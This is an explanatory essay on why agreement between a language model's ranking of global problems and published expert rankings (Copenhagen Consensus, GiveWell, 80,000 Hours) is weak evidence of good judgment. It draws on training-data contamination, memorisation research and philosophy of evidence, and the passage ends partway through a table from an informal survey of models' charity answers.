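# Testing language models against expert cause prioritisations: the problem of circularity

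## What are expert cause prioritisations, and how would a model be tested against them?

Cause prioritisation means comparing problems, or ways to address them, by how much good additional effort would do. Donors, aid agencies and people choosing a career all face some version of this question, and several organisations publish answers to it. Three have explained their methods in detail: the Copenhagen Consensus, a project in which economists rank investments in global welfare; GiveWell, an American nonprofit that directs donations to health and development programmes in poor countries; and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers.

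Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also rank the world's problems. An obvious way to test such a ranking is to compare it with an expert one. The tester gives the model a list of problems, asks it to order them by importance, and computes the rank correlation between the two orderings (a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely they agree). The tester then treats a high score as a sign of good judgment.

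The test is meant to show whether a model's judgments of importance follow magnitude or discussion volume. Magnitude is how much harm or benefit is at stake in a problem, however much people discuss it. Discussion volume is how much text there is about the problem, whatever that text concludes. A model learns from text, and people do not write about problems in proportion to their size. A model tracks magnitude only if its judgments would differ if the facts differed.

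Expert lists seem like a good test because they depart from popular opinion. When the Copenhagen Consensus met in 2012, readers of the online magazine *Slate* voted on the same proposals as the economists. The readers ranked family planning first, while the economists ranked it 18th. A model that had only learned what people talk about should therefore match the economists' list poorly, and one that matches it well would seem to have learned something better. The strength of this reasoning depends partly on what the experts were doing when they made their lists, which differed considerably from one list to another.

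### How the experts reach their results

The organisers of the Copenhagen Consensus, led by the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg, commission a paper from a specialist on each of about ten global challenges. Other specialists write critical replies, called perspective papers. A panel of eminent economists then reads all the papers, questions the authors and decides how to spend an imaginary budget.

The main measure in the papers is the benefit-cost ratio, which is all the good a proposal would do, expressed in money, divided by all it would cost. To calculate it, an economist has to put a monetary value on health and decide how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. *How to Spend $75 Billion to Make the World a Better Place* (Lomborg, 2013) gives the assumptions for the 2012 round. The economists in that round valued a year of healthy life at 1,000 dollars and again at 5,000, and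 discounted the future at 3 percent a year and again at 6. The discount rate matters a great deal when benefits arrive slowly. A benefit of 100 dollars thirty years from now counts for 41 dollars today at 3 percent and 17 at 6 percent.

In the 2004 round, eight economists ranked proposals for spending a notional 50 billion dollars. According to Copenhagen Consensus (2005), they discussed 38 proposals but had enough information to rank only 17, which they placed in four bands from "very good" to "bad". Control of HIV/AIDS came first, followed by micronutrients for malnourished people, free trade and malaria control. Sachs's critique of the exercise, *Seeking a global solution*, counts 32 proposals, whereas the Minneapolis Fed's *Setting Global Priorities* counts 38 and gives 32 as the number of problems from which the panel had earlier picked its ten.

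The 2012 panel had five members, four of them Nobel laureates, and 75 billion dollars to spend over four years. Lomborg reports that they considered 39 proposals, ranked 30 and funded 16. Each economist ranked the proposals alone, and the panel endorsed the median of the five rankings. A bundle of measures against undernutrition in small children ranked first, ahead of a subsidy for malaria drugs and wider childhood immunisation. The panel relied mainly on costs and benefits, but its members also considered how far they trusted each estimate, whether a country had the institutions to carry out a proposal, and how urgent it was on ethical or humanitarian grounds. The final ranking therefore reflects a good deal of judgment as well as the ratios of benefits to costs.

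For its 2023 round, the project looked for policies in the poorer half of the world with a benefit-cost ratio above 15, using a discount rate of 8 percent, and presented twelve "best buys" without ranking them. A tester could sort the twelve by ratio, which would put childhood immunisation, at more than 100 to 1, above malaria nets at 48 and agricultural research at 33. But no panel has endorsed that ranking.

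GiveWell assesses programmes that real organisations run, such as the distribution of insecticide-treated bed nets, and builds a cost-effectiveness model for each. Some programmes prevent deaths and others raise incomes, so GiveWell uses what it calls moral weights to compare them in a common unit. GiveWell (2025) assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for one year. On this scale, averting the death of a newborn counts for 84, that of a five-year-old for 134, and that of a forty-year-old for 86, while averting a year of healthy life lost to disability counts for 2.3. In one of its simplified examples, a grant that prevents 100 deaths of one-year-olds, at 127 units each, produces 12,700 units. A grant that corrects 100 cases of clubfoot for fifty years produces about 2,725 units (100 cases × 50 years × 0.237 for the severity of the condition × 2.3).

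The weights are a blend of GiveWell's earlier staff values, a 2019 survey of about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya, and a 2020 survey of about 70 large donors. GiveWell openly dislikes the result. It concedes in *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* that its approach lacks a fully clear rationale and that some of its staff would choose quite different values. GiveWell (2025) also acknowledges that valuing a life at about 100 times a doubled yearly income has made income programmes less likely to qualify for funding.

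GiveWell compares programmes against a benchmark, the good done by giving cash to people who live on 2.15 dollars a day, which it values at about 0.003 units per dollar. Since May 2026, a programme has had to do at least six times as much good per dollar as the benchmark to qualify. A programme whose only effect was to save the lives of one-year-olds would therefore have to save one for roughly 7,000 dollars or less. GiveWell describes its estimates as "extremely rough" and uses them mainly to decide whether a programme meets this bar, and much less to distinguish between the programmes that do, although people often treat the numbers as a ranking.

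80,000 Hours ranks whole problems, and for a particular purpose: to find where one more person could do the most good. It compares problems on three factors. Scale is how much is at stake. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into the problem. Tractability, or solvability, is how much progress additional effort would bring. At one time 80,000 Hours put numbers on these, and defined tractability as the share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. With definitions of that kind the three factors multiply:

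good done per extra dollar = (good done per percent of the problem solved) × (percent solved per percent increase in resources) × (percent increase in resources per extra dollar)

The terms are scale, tractability and neglectedness in that order, and the intermediate units cancel.

80,000 Hours has since stopped using numerical estimates. Arden Koehler, who had the final say over its website, explained that the estimates had not really shaped anyone's views and looked more precise than they were. In the process she described, she surveyed staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, then combined the answers herself by adjusting the previous list, without a vote or a formula. She expected her own views to have an outsized influence. For research and advice, 80,000 Hours relies mainly on people who work on AI, on existential risk (threats to humanity's entire future) or in effective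 altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) describes a revision that made the list close to a single ranking. AI systems that seize power come first, then people who use AI to seize it, then catastrophic pandemics. War between great powers, factory farming, the suffering of wild animals, global health and climate change appear further down. Much of this order depends on moral and empirical premises that 80,000 Hours states. Someone who gave no special weight to future generations or catastrophic risks, expected less from AI, and was less willing to bet on uncertain projects would rank factory farming and global health higher. If that person also set aside the interests of animals, global health might come first.

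### Agreement with which experts?

The three organisations therefore rank investments, programmes and problems, and a ranking of one kind can't be converted into a ranking of another. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Ranking the Opportunities* (2004), an extract from the project's book, the 2004 economists stress that they "ranked solutions, not problems". They considered civil war, bad government and financial instability important, but had seen few convincing proposals for dealing with them, so civil war's low rank or absence in their results is not a judgement of how much it matters.

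Climate change shows the difficulty. The 2012 ranking does not give it a single place. Research into cooling the planet artificially is 12th and research into green energy 17th, while agricultural research, which the panel valued partly for its effect on the climate, is 6th. The 80,000 Hours list treats climate change as one problem and places it near the bottom. GiveWell's models for its top charities cover malaria medicine, bed nets, vitamin A and incentives for vaccination, but not climate change. If a language model put climate change third out of ten problems, somebody would have to decide how that answer corresponds to each expert source before judging whether the model agreed with it.

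A test needs to specify at least the items, the question and the purpose of the ranking before its score means much. "Which of these problems is most important?" fits none of the three sources well. "Where would an extra 75 billion dollars do the most good?" fits the Copenhagen panel, and "where could one more person do the most good with a career?" fits 80,000 Hours. Even with a question that fits, the model and the experts may differ over values, such as how much an animal's suffering matters compared with a human's, and a low score caused by that difference is not a sign of ignorance.

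### Scoring the agreement

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* items without ties, take the difference *d* between the two ranks of each item, square it, add up the squares, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give -1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0. Five proposals on chronic disease from the 2012 round can serve as a worked example, since Lomborg gives the panel's ranking and the estimated benefits for each.

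| Proposal | Panel's order among the five (place in full ranking) | Benefit per dollar spent | Deaths averted per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B vaccination | 1 (9th) | $10 | about 150,000 |
| Cheap drugs for acute heart attacks | 2 (10th) | $25 | up to 300,000 |
| Campaign to reduce salt | 3 (11th) | $20 | over 1.3 million |
| Combined pill against heart disease | 4 (19th) | $4 | 1.6 million |
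| Higher tobacco taxes | 5 (22nd) | $40 | over 1 million |

Suppose a model orders the five strictly by the economists' own ratios of benefit per dollar: tobacco taxes, heart attack drugs, salt, hepatitis B, combined pill. Hepatitis B is first for the panel and fourth for the model, a difference of 3. The drugs and the salt campaign have the same rank in both orders. The combined pill differs by 1 and tobacco taxes by 4. The squared differences are 9, 0, 0, 1 and 16, which add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 26)/(5 × 24) = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. This would count as mild disagreement with the economists, even though the model followed their ratios.

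Five items are too few for a serious test. There are only 120 ways to order them, and five of those score 0.9 or better, so a model that guessed at random would score that high about 4 percent of the time. With all 30 of the panel's proposals, a random guess would almost never do so. Even on a long list, a swap at the bottom lowers Spearman's coefficient exactly as much as a swap at the top, although the money goes to the top items. The coefficient also ignores how far apart the items are in value, and 80,000 Hours thinks work on the most pressing problems could be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on more familiar causes. Finally, the short formula assumes that no two items tie, but a pass mark like GiveWell's produces mostly ties. A tester then has to give tied items their average rank and compute an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

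### Magnitude and priority

Now suppose the model orders the same five proposals by deaths averted, the last column of the table. The combined pill comes first, then salt, tobacco, heart attack drugs and hepatitis B. The squared differences add up to 34, so ρ = 1 − 204/120 = −0.7. Even if its estimates of deaths averted were exactly right, the model would score worse than random shuffling, which averages 0, while a model that had memorised the panel's order would score 1.

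These five proposals don't show that the panel had its priorities in the wrong order. Deaths averted depend on the size of a programme, and Lomborg puts the cost of the combined pill at 32 billion dollars a year, which the panel could not have afforded, against 122 million for the hepatitis B vaccine. Still, the gap reflects a general difference between magnitude, which is how much is at stake, and priority, which is the value of additional effort. Priority depends on magnitude, on what people are already doing and on how solvable the problem is. All three organisations are trying to assess priority.

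The comparison between climate change and pandemics in 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* shows that an extra dollar can do far more good on one problem than on another of the same size. 80,000 Hours puts total climate finance at about 1.6 trillion dollars a year, and spending to prevent the worst pandemics at probably under 10 billion. Another 10 million dollars would therefore raise pandemic spending by at least a tenth of a percent, and climate spending by less than a thousandth of a percent. If a given percentage increase in resources solved the same share of either problem, climate change would have to be at least 160 times as large for an extra dollar to do as much good there. 80,000 Hours also thinks the worst pandemics are larger in scale.

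Priority can also change while magnitude stays the same. 80,000 Hours says its list would have to be totally different if everyone followed its advice, because the neglected problems would no longer be neglected. GiveWell lowered its bar in 2026 from eight times the benchmark to six because it expected to have more money to give away. Programmes that would have failed the year before now pass, although nothing about the diseases they treat has changed. A large problem can also rank low. 80,000 Hours says cheaply preventable or manageable illness kills around 10 million people a year in poorer countries, yet it places global health second from last among its main problems.

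So an expert list is at best an indirect check on how well a model judges the size of problems. A model may score low because it ranked problems by size, while the experts ranked them by how much good the next dollar would do.

### What the model has already read

A high score has a different problem, which comes from how developers train language models. They first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and then train it further to answer questions helpfully. The training data contain little or no text from after a certain date, called the training cutoff.

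The Copenhagen rankings of 2004 and 2012 were published many years before any current model's training cutoff. They are on the open web, as are GiveWell's weights and successive versions of the 80,000 Hours list, and other outlets reprint them. *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), for example, reprints the 80,000 Hours list. Only recent changes, such as GiveWell's bar of May 2026, might be new to a model.

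Researchers who build tests for language models use "contamination" to mean the presence of a test's answers, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. A blog post that argues for the panel's first choice over its tenth, or an encyclopedia entry that reports the result, counts as a close variant because it reveals part of the answer. Contamination describes only the training data, not how the model uses it. Document reproduction occurs when a model's judgments repeat the conclusions of particular texts it was trained on, even if it doesn't quote them.

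## Why does agreement with a published ranking prove so little?

A tester who takes a high score against an expert ranking as a sign of good judgment is reasoning roughly like this:

1. The experts' ranking tracks magnitude.
2. The model's ranking agrees with the experts' ranking.
3. So the model's ranking tracks magnitude.

Agreement with the 2012 Copenhagen ranking doesn't show that a model grasps the magnitude of the problems, because copying the ranking would produce perfect agreement. To draw that conclusion, the tester must also assume that a model with no such grasp would probably have disagreed with the experts. This is a reasonable assumption about someone who has never come across the ranking, since there are more than 10³² ways to order 30 proposals and very few of them resemble the panel's. But it is false for a model that was trained on the ranking and can repeat it.

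The test is circular because the tester may get the experts' opinion back instead of a second opinion about the world to compare with it. The premise about the experts is also doubtful, since they rank by priority, but the argument would fail even if the experts were right about everything.

Industrial psychologists face a similar problem. To find out whether an employment test picks good workers, they compare people's scores with a measure of job performance, such as a supervisor's rating, which they call the criterion. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes such comparisons as long central to justifying the use of tests in civilian and military selection. But a supervisor who has seen the scores may expect more of the high scorers and rate them higher, and the test will then seem to predict performance even if it measures nothing useful.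 McGraw Hill's *Psychological Testing and Assessment* calls this criterion contamination, meaning that the criterion is based, wholly or partly, on the predictor. Brogden and Taylor complained in *The theory and classification of criterion bias* (1950) that psychologists insisted on validating their tests but gave little systematic thought to how they constructed the criteria.

With language models, the information passes in the opposite direction, from the experts' ranking to the model. The effect on the correlation is the same, but the usual remedy isn't available. An employer can hide the test scores from the supervisors, but it is too late to hide the experts' ranking because the model has already learned from it.

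### Five explanations of agreement

A model can come to agree with experts in at least five ways, of which copying is only one, and they have different implications for a problem that no expert has ranked. In an invented case, a contaminant in cheap cooking fuel kills 400,000 people a year, and almost nobody has written about it. A tester gives the model a short briefing on the deaths, the current spending and the likely effect of spending more, then asks where the problem belongs among ten familiar ones.

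| Explanation | Why the model agrees with the published list | What to expect for the fuel contaminant |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude tracking | Its judgments depend on how much is at stake | A high place, which drops if the briefing gives 4,000 deaths instead |
| Document reproduction | It repeats the conclusions of texts it learned from | A guess, or the place of a listed problem that sounds similar; the figures matter little |
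| Following discussion volume | It ranks much-discussed problems high, and so do the experts | A low place, whatever the death toll |
| Applying the experts' method | It works out scale, neglectedness and solvability, or costs and benefits, for itself | A place that moves with spending and solvability as well as with deaths |
| Learning from the same evidence | It and the experts drew on the same statistics and trials | Little help from what it has learned, which covers other problems but not this one |

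These explanations overlap, and several could apply to a model at once, or one could apply for malaria and another for nuclear war. Learning from the same evidence as the experts is also how a model would normally come to track magnitude. A model that has learned from mortality statistics tracks the number of deaths as well as the statistics do. But if a country fails to record most of its deaths from some disease, the model and the experts will both underestimate it, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

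A model that applies the experts' method ranks problems by priority rather than magnitude. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling the resources spent on a problem might reduce its damage by 10 to 100 percent where progress is easy, and by perhaps 1 percent where it is slow. Suppose doubling the effort against the fuel contaminant would prevent a tenth of the deaths, or 40,000 a year. Each death averted would cost 500 dollars if current spending is 20 million dollars a year, and 50,000 dollars if it is 2 billion. The same number of people die in both cases, but a model using this method would rank the problem much lower in the second.

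Following the method wouldn't necessarily reproduce the 80,000 Hours list, because 80,000 Hours doesn't compile it with a formula. Two careful people could apply the three factors and get different rankings. A near-perfect match with the published list would therefore be a little suspicious, since it would include the parts that depended on the judgment of particular staff.

Agreement with the 80,000 Hours list does count against the idea that the model just ranks problems by how much they are discussed. 80,000 Hours' *The world's biggest problems* says the most pressing problems are "not the problems that first come to mind". This is partly because 80,000 Hours marks problems down when they already get attention. It says that if working on one of its top problems were common sense, "we'd need to derank" it. Its list has pandemics near the top and climate change, which gets far more money,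 at the bottom. A model that ranked problems by public attention would match this list poorly.

80,000 Hours marks causes down for the attention they already get, and a model that had copied its list would do very well because the list already includes those deductions. Good agreement is therefore some evidence that the model isn't simply ranking causes by how much attention they get, but no evidence that it isn't copying the list.

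Even the evidence that a model isn't simply following the volume of discussion is weaker than it looks. 80,000 Hours measures neglect mostly by counting money and people, and a problem can be short of both and still be widely written about. It says that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing the risks from AI, but a lot has been written about AI. The wording of the question could also matter, because people who write about "the most pressing problems" may be unusually interested in AI and pandemics. A model that followed the volume of discussion within that kind of writing might produce an order similar to that of 80,000 Hours without copying any particular list.

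### The magazine readers of 2012

The 2012 *Slate* vote shows that these explanations are hard to tell apart even in people. Lomborg's *Big Problems, Big Solutions* (2012) announced ten articles, each summarising one research paper for that year's Copenhagen Consensus. Each article carried a poll. The economists were considering the same research in Copenhagen at the time, and Copenhagen Consensus says readers were asked basically the same question as the laureates.

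The voters had just read about the costs and benefits of the proposals, or could have, so their votes were not a sample of uninformed opinion.

Slate's *Family Planning, Better Nutrition, and No More Smoking* (2012) gives readers' ranking of 22 solutions while voting was still open. Eleven of the 22 were among the sixteen investments that the panel chose to fund, and on those eleven the readers' and panel's rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.84. Of these, both put the bundle of micronutrients first, with malaria drugs and childhood immunisation in the next two places. Comparing only these eleven overstates the agreement, because it leaves out proposals that readers liked and the panel rejected. Adding two of them, family planning (first for the readers, 18th for the panel) and tobacco taxes (third and 22nd), lowers the correlation to 0.18.

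The readers may have shown good judgment on the eleven. The correlation would look the same, though, if they had followed the emphasis of the articles, which the project's own director wrote, or remembered that the 2008 Copenhagen panel had put micronutrients first. They can't have copied the 2012 panel, which had not yet published its ranking, but they and the economists were relying on the same research, which could also explain the correlation.

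The disagreements are better evidence of how the economists and the readers reached their views. Slate's *How Better Nutrition for Children Helps* (2012), the closing article, reports that the panel doubted whether family planning programmes could reach all the women who wanted contraception, and thought tobacco taxes depended on political will rather than funds. The economists had also read the critical replies to each paper. The readers raised overpopulation in the comments on almost every challenge, and family planning went straight to the top of the poll and stayed there. They don't seem to have simply followed the economists' ratios, since they put salt reduction last in the interim table despite its estimated return of 20 dollars for every dollar spent.

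### How far a score should move an estimate

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how little a high score can be worth. Take only two explanations, that the model tracks magnitude and that it reproduces documents, and give each a probability of 0.5 before the test. A model that tracks magnitude has, say, a 0.8 chance of agreeing closely with a published list. The chance is below 1 because it might differ from the experts over values, or because they ranked by priority. A model that reproduces documents has a 0.95 chance, because it has the list. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

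P(tracks | agrees) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.400 / 0.875 ≈ 0.46

The model has passed the test, and the tester should be slightly less confident that it tracks magnitude than before.

Suppose the tester instead uses a list that the model can't have seen. Agreement is now harder for both kinds of model. Say the chance is 0.6 for a model that tracks magnitude and 0.2 for one that reproduces documents, since the second might still guess well from similar problems. By the same formula, the probability that a passing model tracks magnitude is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. A pass is less likely than with the published list, but it is much stronger evidence that the model tracks magnitude.

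The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two chances, which is 0.84 for the published list and 3 for the unseen one. More tests on published lists don't help, because agreement with three of them, even if each counted as separate evidence, would lower the probability of tracking to 0.37. The result also depends on the starting probability. A tester who starts out thinking copying much more likely, and gives tracking a probability of only 0.2, ends at 0.17 after agreement with the published list and 0.43 after agreement with the unseen one.

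A published list is still useful for detecting models that lack knowledge of the subject. If we add a third kind of model, one that has no information about the subject and a 0.05 chance of agreeing closely by luck, each kind starts with a probability of one third. After agreement, the probability of the uninformed model falls to 0.03, while tracking rises from 0.33 to 0.44 and reproduction to 0.53. After disagreement, the probability of the uninformed model rises to 0.79. A tester can therefore reasonably use the 2012 ranking to discard weak models, but agreement does little to show whether a model that passes is tracking or reproducing.

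### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have argued about a version of this problem since the nineteenth century. They ask whether a theory gains more support from predicting evidence than from accommodating it, which means that the theory's author already had the evidence and built the theory to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the early dispute between William Whewell, who held that a theory couldn't correctly predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill, who thought that such successes should impress only the ignorant. Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) counts Leibniz, Peirce and Popper on Whewell's side and Keynes on Mill's.

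Maher imagined two people predicting a coin flip. The first watches 99 flips, writes down the results, and adds that the 100th flip will be heads. The second writes down all 100 results before the coin is flipped, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both have written the same sequence, but only the second person's forecast of the 100th flip deserves much trust. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so it is far more likely that the second person has some reliable method, however strange that would be. The first person's 99 correct entries are no evidence of a method, because that person copied them from the results. Similarly, if a model has read the experts' list, its agreement with that list is no evidence that it has a reliable method for ranking causes.

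The tester is assessing a source of rankings rather than a single ranking, and wants to know whether its next answer will be any good, so it matters a great deal how the source arrived at its earlier answers. This can be true even if Keynes was right to call the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary", on the grounds that the support evidence gives a hypothesis shouldn't depend on which came first. John Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), also denies that the order in time matters in itself. They may well be right about theories, and a ranking, too, is as good or bad as the reasons for it, whoever repeats it.

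Roger White's version of the argument applies best to this case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, White compares a theorist to an archer. When her theory fits the data, either she designed it to fit or she has a reliable aim at the truth, so the fit is evidence of good aim only if she didn't design it to fit.

Data can strongly support a hypothesis that was constructed from them. Colin Howson's example is an urn of black and white tickets. Someone draws a large number of tickets, replacing each one, and proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share in the draws. The draws support this hypothesis very well, even though it came straight from them. This is a counterexample to Ronald Giere's argument that a hypothesis gets no support at all from facts used to construct it. If Giere were right, no model could get credit for anything it had learned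 from its training data, which would be absurd.

Deborah Mayo explains the difference with the idea of a severe test, which a hypothesis would probably fail if it were false. An average calculated from a class's exam scores passes a severe test, because a false average wouldn't match the scores. Agreement with a published list isn't a severe test of the claim that a model tracks magnitude, because on the numbers above, a model that only reproduced documents would have a 0.95 chance of agreeing. The objection is therefore to a particular use of the training data. A model that worked out its ranking from mortality statistics is in much the same position as the person with the urn.

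Marc Lange changed the coin example so that the 99 results strictly alternate between tails and heads. Now the person who watched the flips can forecast the next one about as well as the person who predicted them all, because the pattern is obvious. A model could likewise read a ranking, understand the principle behind it and apply it to new cases. But the 2012 ranking has no obvious pattern, so someone who has memorised all 30 places can't tell from the order alone where a 31st proposal would go.

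### Followers who agree with their leader

In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman considers how much more a layperson should trust an expert's claim when a second expert agrees with it. He argues that the agreement adds nothing if the second expert believes whatever the first believes, as a guru's follower does. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people is no better than hearing it from one if they have all repeated it uncritically.

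The argument can be put in probabilities. Call the experts X and Y and the claim H. The support that X's belief gives H depends on how much likelier X is to believe H when it is true than when it is false. Y's agreement then multiplies that support by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is false)

If Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, this ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y doesn't have to follow X every time. The chance of following could be 0.8 or 0.4, as long as it is the same in both cases.

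Suppose the economists endorse 80 percent of true claims about priorities and 20 percent of false ones, so that their endorsement favours a claim by 4 to 1. A model that repeats 90 percent of what they endorse, true or false, leaves the odds at 0.72 to 0.18, which is still 4 to 1. A second model that repeats 90 percent of their true endorsements but only half of their false ones raises the odds to 0.72 to 0.10, or about 7 to 1. A comparison with the economists' list can't distinguish between the two models, because it counts every disagreement as a mistake by the model.

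A model can read the experts without becoming a mere follower. Goldman describes two ways for Y to reach a view partly independent of X's. Y can bypass X altogether, as a second eyewitness or a separate experiment does. Or Y can listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, find answers to them and only then agree. The Copenhagen panel did something like the second when it read the commissioned papers alongside their critiques. A language model might conceivably do the same, but its agreement with the final list wouldn't show that it had.

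### Is there anything wrong with repeating a good source?

The best objection to all this is that people get most of their knowledge from others, so a model that faithfully repeats good experts should not be held to a higher standard. Someone who learns from competent economists that a malaria programme does more good than a dam knows it, even if she has never seen the calculation. Goldman discusses the philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, who hold that a person has some reason to believe what others tell her, even without evidence that they are reliable, unless something counts against it.

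The objection succeeds for problems on the list. If the experts are right and the model repeats them accurately, its answers are right, and a user who wants to know what the Copenhagen panel concluded gets what they need. Goldman also allows for a weak sense of "expert", someone who knows the evidence and opinions in a field but isn't necessarily right about its main questions. A model that reproduces documents could come close to being an expert in this sense.

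A model's answers are only as current as its sources. 80,000 Hours has concentrated on AI since April 2025. It no longer actively investigates unrelated problems and warns that its views on them are unlikely to stay up to date. A model that repeats where 80,000 Hours ranks global health or factory farming may be passing on a judgment that nobody is updating.

The objection fails for problems that are not on any list. An expert in Goldman's stronger sense can also find true answers to new questions in the field, and someone who only repeats a source's answers does not gain that skill. In one of Goldman's examples, you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each car that passes. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Suppose, to extend the example, that a friend who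 can see has been whispering the descriptions to him. Every description so far was correct, and you did no worse by believing him than by believing the friend. But once the friend goes home, the blindfolded man's perfect record gives you no reason to trust what he says about the next car.

Goldman thinks the best evidence of expertise a layperson can get may be a track record of answers given before the layperson could check them. Few people in 2000 could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something. Testing a model on judgments it can't have read applies the same idea to cause prioritisation, but the check is weaker because people will never be able to simply observe which of the world's problems was the largest.

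## Do models repeat these sources?

A model is more likely to memorise a ranking that appears many times in its training data, so it matters how many copies of the expert lists and the figures behind them are in public text.

### Copies of the rankings

An online encyclopedia article about the Copenhagen Consensus lists in order the 16 investments that the 2012 panel chose to fund. It also lists all 30 places in the 2008 ranking, from vitamin A and zinc for children (first) to cuts in carbon dioxide emissions (last). A model that memorised this one article could reproduce the whole 2008 ranking and the top half of the 2012 ranking in a test.

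The 80,000 Hours list of nine problems, as Small Wars Journal reprinted it in January 2026, is only 22 words long, so a short excerpt or a forum comment can contain the whole list in order.

The twelve policies from the 2023 Copenhagen round have also circulated widely. Lomborg wrote an op-ed about them at the end of 2025, and newspapers in at least nine countries ran it. The earliest dated copy is The Jakarta Post's *How to help the world's poor most effectively* (2025), from 17 December. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Affordable policies that deliver astonishing returns* (2025), the Dhaka Tribune's *How to help the poor* (2026) and the London version, Lomborg's *12 cost-effective ways to help the world's poorest* (2026), have nearly the same text. Papers in Ethiopia, Ghana, Lebanon, Namibia and the Philippines also printed the op-ed.

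The op-ed names only some of the twelve policies and doesn't rank them. But it gives returns per dollar of about 40 dollars for micronutrients in pregnancy, 46 to 48 for tuberculosis treatment and bed nets, and 65 to 80 for better teaching. A model that has memorised these figures can rank the three groups.

Models whose training data end before December 2025 can't have learned from this op-ed, but Lomborg has written similar columns for years. According to a biography published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2015), his monthly column appeared in around 40 papers in 19 languages. Others have also repeated the twelve policies, including the economics blog Conversable Economist in *Development Policies with the Best Benefit-Cost Ratios* (2024).

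### Why repetition matters

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the next word of each training text slightly more probable. One copy of a text produces a small adjustment that later texts can undo. The adjustments from many copies add up, and eventually the model can continue the text from its opening words.

*FictionalQA* (2025) traces this finding to work by Carlini and colleagues in 2019, and calls it the most widely corroborated result on memorisation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes two results from 2022. The first is that memorisation rises faster than the number of copies, so models seldom memorise texts with few copies. The second is that models trained on data full of duplicates produced about ten times as much memorised text as models trained on data without them.

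*Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method with adjustable pressure to memorise. The researchers gave models the beginning of a sequence and measured the probability the models assigned to the true continuation. Stronger pressure improved recall of every kind of sequence, but the models always recalled frequent sequences better than rare ones.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) examines why some sequences need many copies before a model memorises them. In the Pythia models, a family of open models built for research, the adjustments from other training texts often counteracted those from the duplicated sequences. This caused the models to forget the duplicated sequences, and more copies made up for the forgetting.

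*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that near copies of a text, as well as exact copies, contribute to memorisation. In the Pile, a large public collection of training text, a tenth of the sequences that occur 32 times have more than 32 further near copies. Lomborg's op-ed has near copies too. The version printed in the Philippines, *How to help the world's poor most effectively* (Lomborg, 2026), has a new opening about "each scarce peso", and the Namibian version, *How to Help the World's Poor Most in 2026* (Lomborg, 2026), is shorter. A developer who deleted only exact duplicates would keep both.

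Nine newspaper copies are still not many. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) explains that a small part of the text on the web, such as Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, accounts for a very large number of duplicates. But the same survey notes that models memorise some text with little or no duplication, and *FictionalQA* adds that larger models need fewer repetitions.

Most of these studies test whether a model can reproduce a text word for word, and don't count paraphrases as duplicates. They may therefore understate how easily a model learns that micronutrients came first in 2012, because it can learn this without remembering any particular sentence.

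When a training corpus is public, researchers can measure exposure by building a searchable index of it and counting the documents that contain a distinctive string, such as the first three items of a ranking, or a near copy that differs by a few words. This count will be too low because it misses paraphrases. The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish their training data, so for those models a count in a public corpus could only suggest how common a ranking is on the web. The newspaper and encyclopedia copies make exposure likely, but they don't show how often a ranking appeared in any particular model's training data.

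### Ten models on giving and careers

The most detailed public evidence on how models answer such questions is an informal test that Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, ran on 9 May 2026. He described it in *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026), a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Trammell put two questions to seven models, testing some with different amounts of time to reason, which made ten configurations in total. He asked, "If you had some money to give away, where would you give it?" He also asked for the best jobs "morally speaking", acknowledging that people disagree but telling the model to pick an answer.

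Trammell scored each answer by how openly it drew on effective altruism:

- 3: it endorses effective altruism by name as the right way to answer the question.
- 2: it endorses the approach without naming it.
- 1: it approvingly cites a framework or organisation associated with the movement, often GiveWell, for some of its points.
- 0: none of these.

He also recorded where each answer ranked the causes that effective altruists usually favour, and took the order of mention as the ranking when the model gave no explicit one. In the tables below, a dash means that the cause is absent, and 2.5 means a tie for second and third place. These are the answers about money, with the highest scores first:

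| Model | Score | Causes listed | AI risk | Other catastrophic risks | Global health | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 (pro) | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | – |
| Opus 4.7 (adaptive) | 3 | 4 | – | 3 | 1 | 2 |
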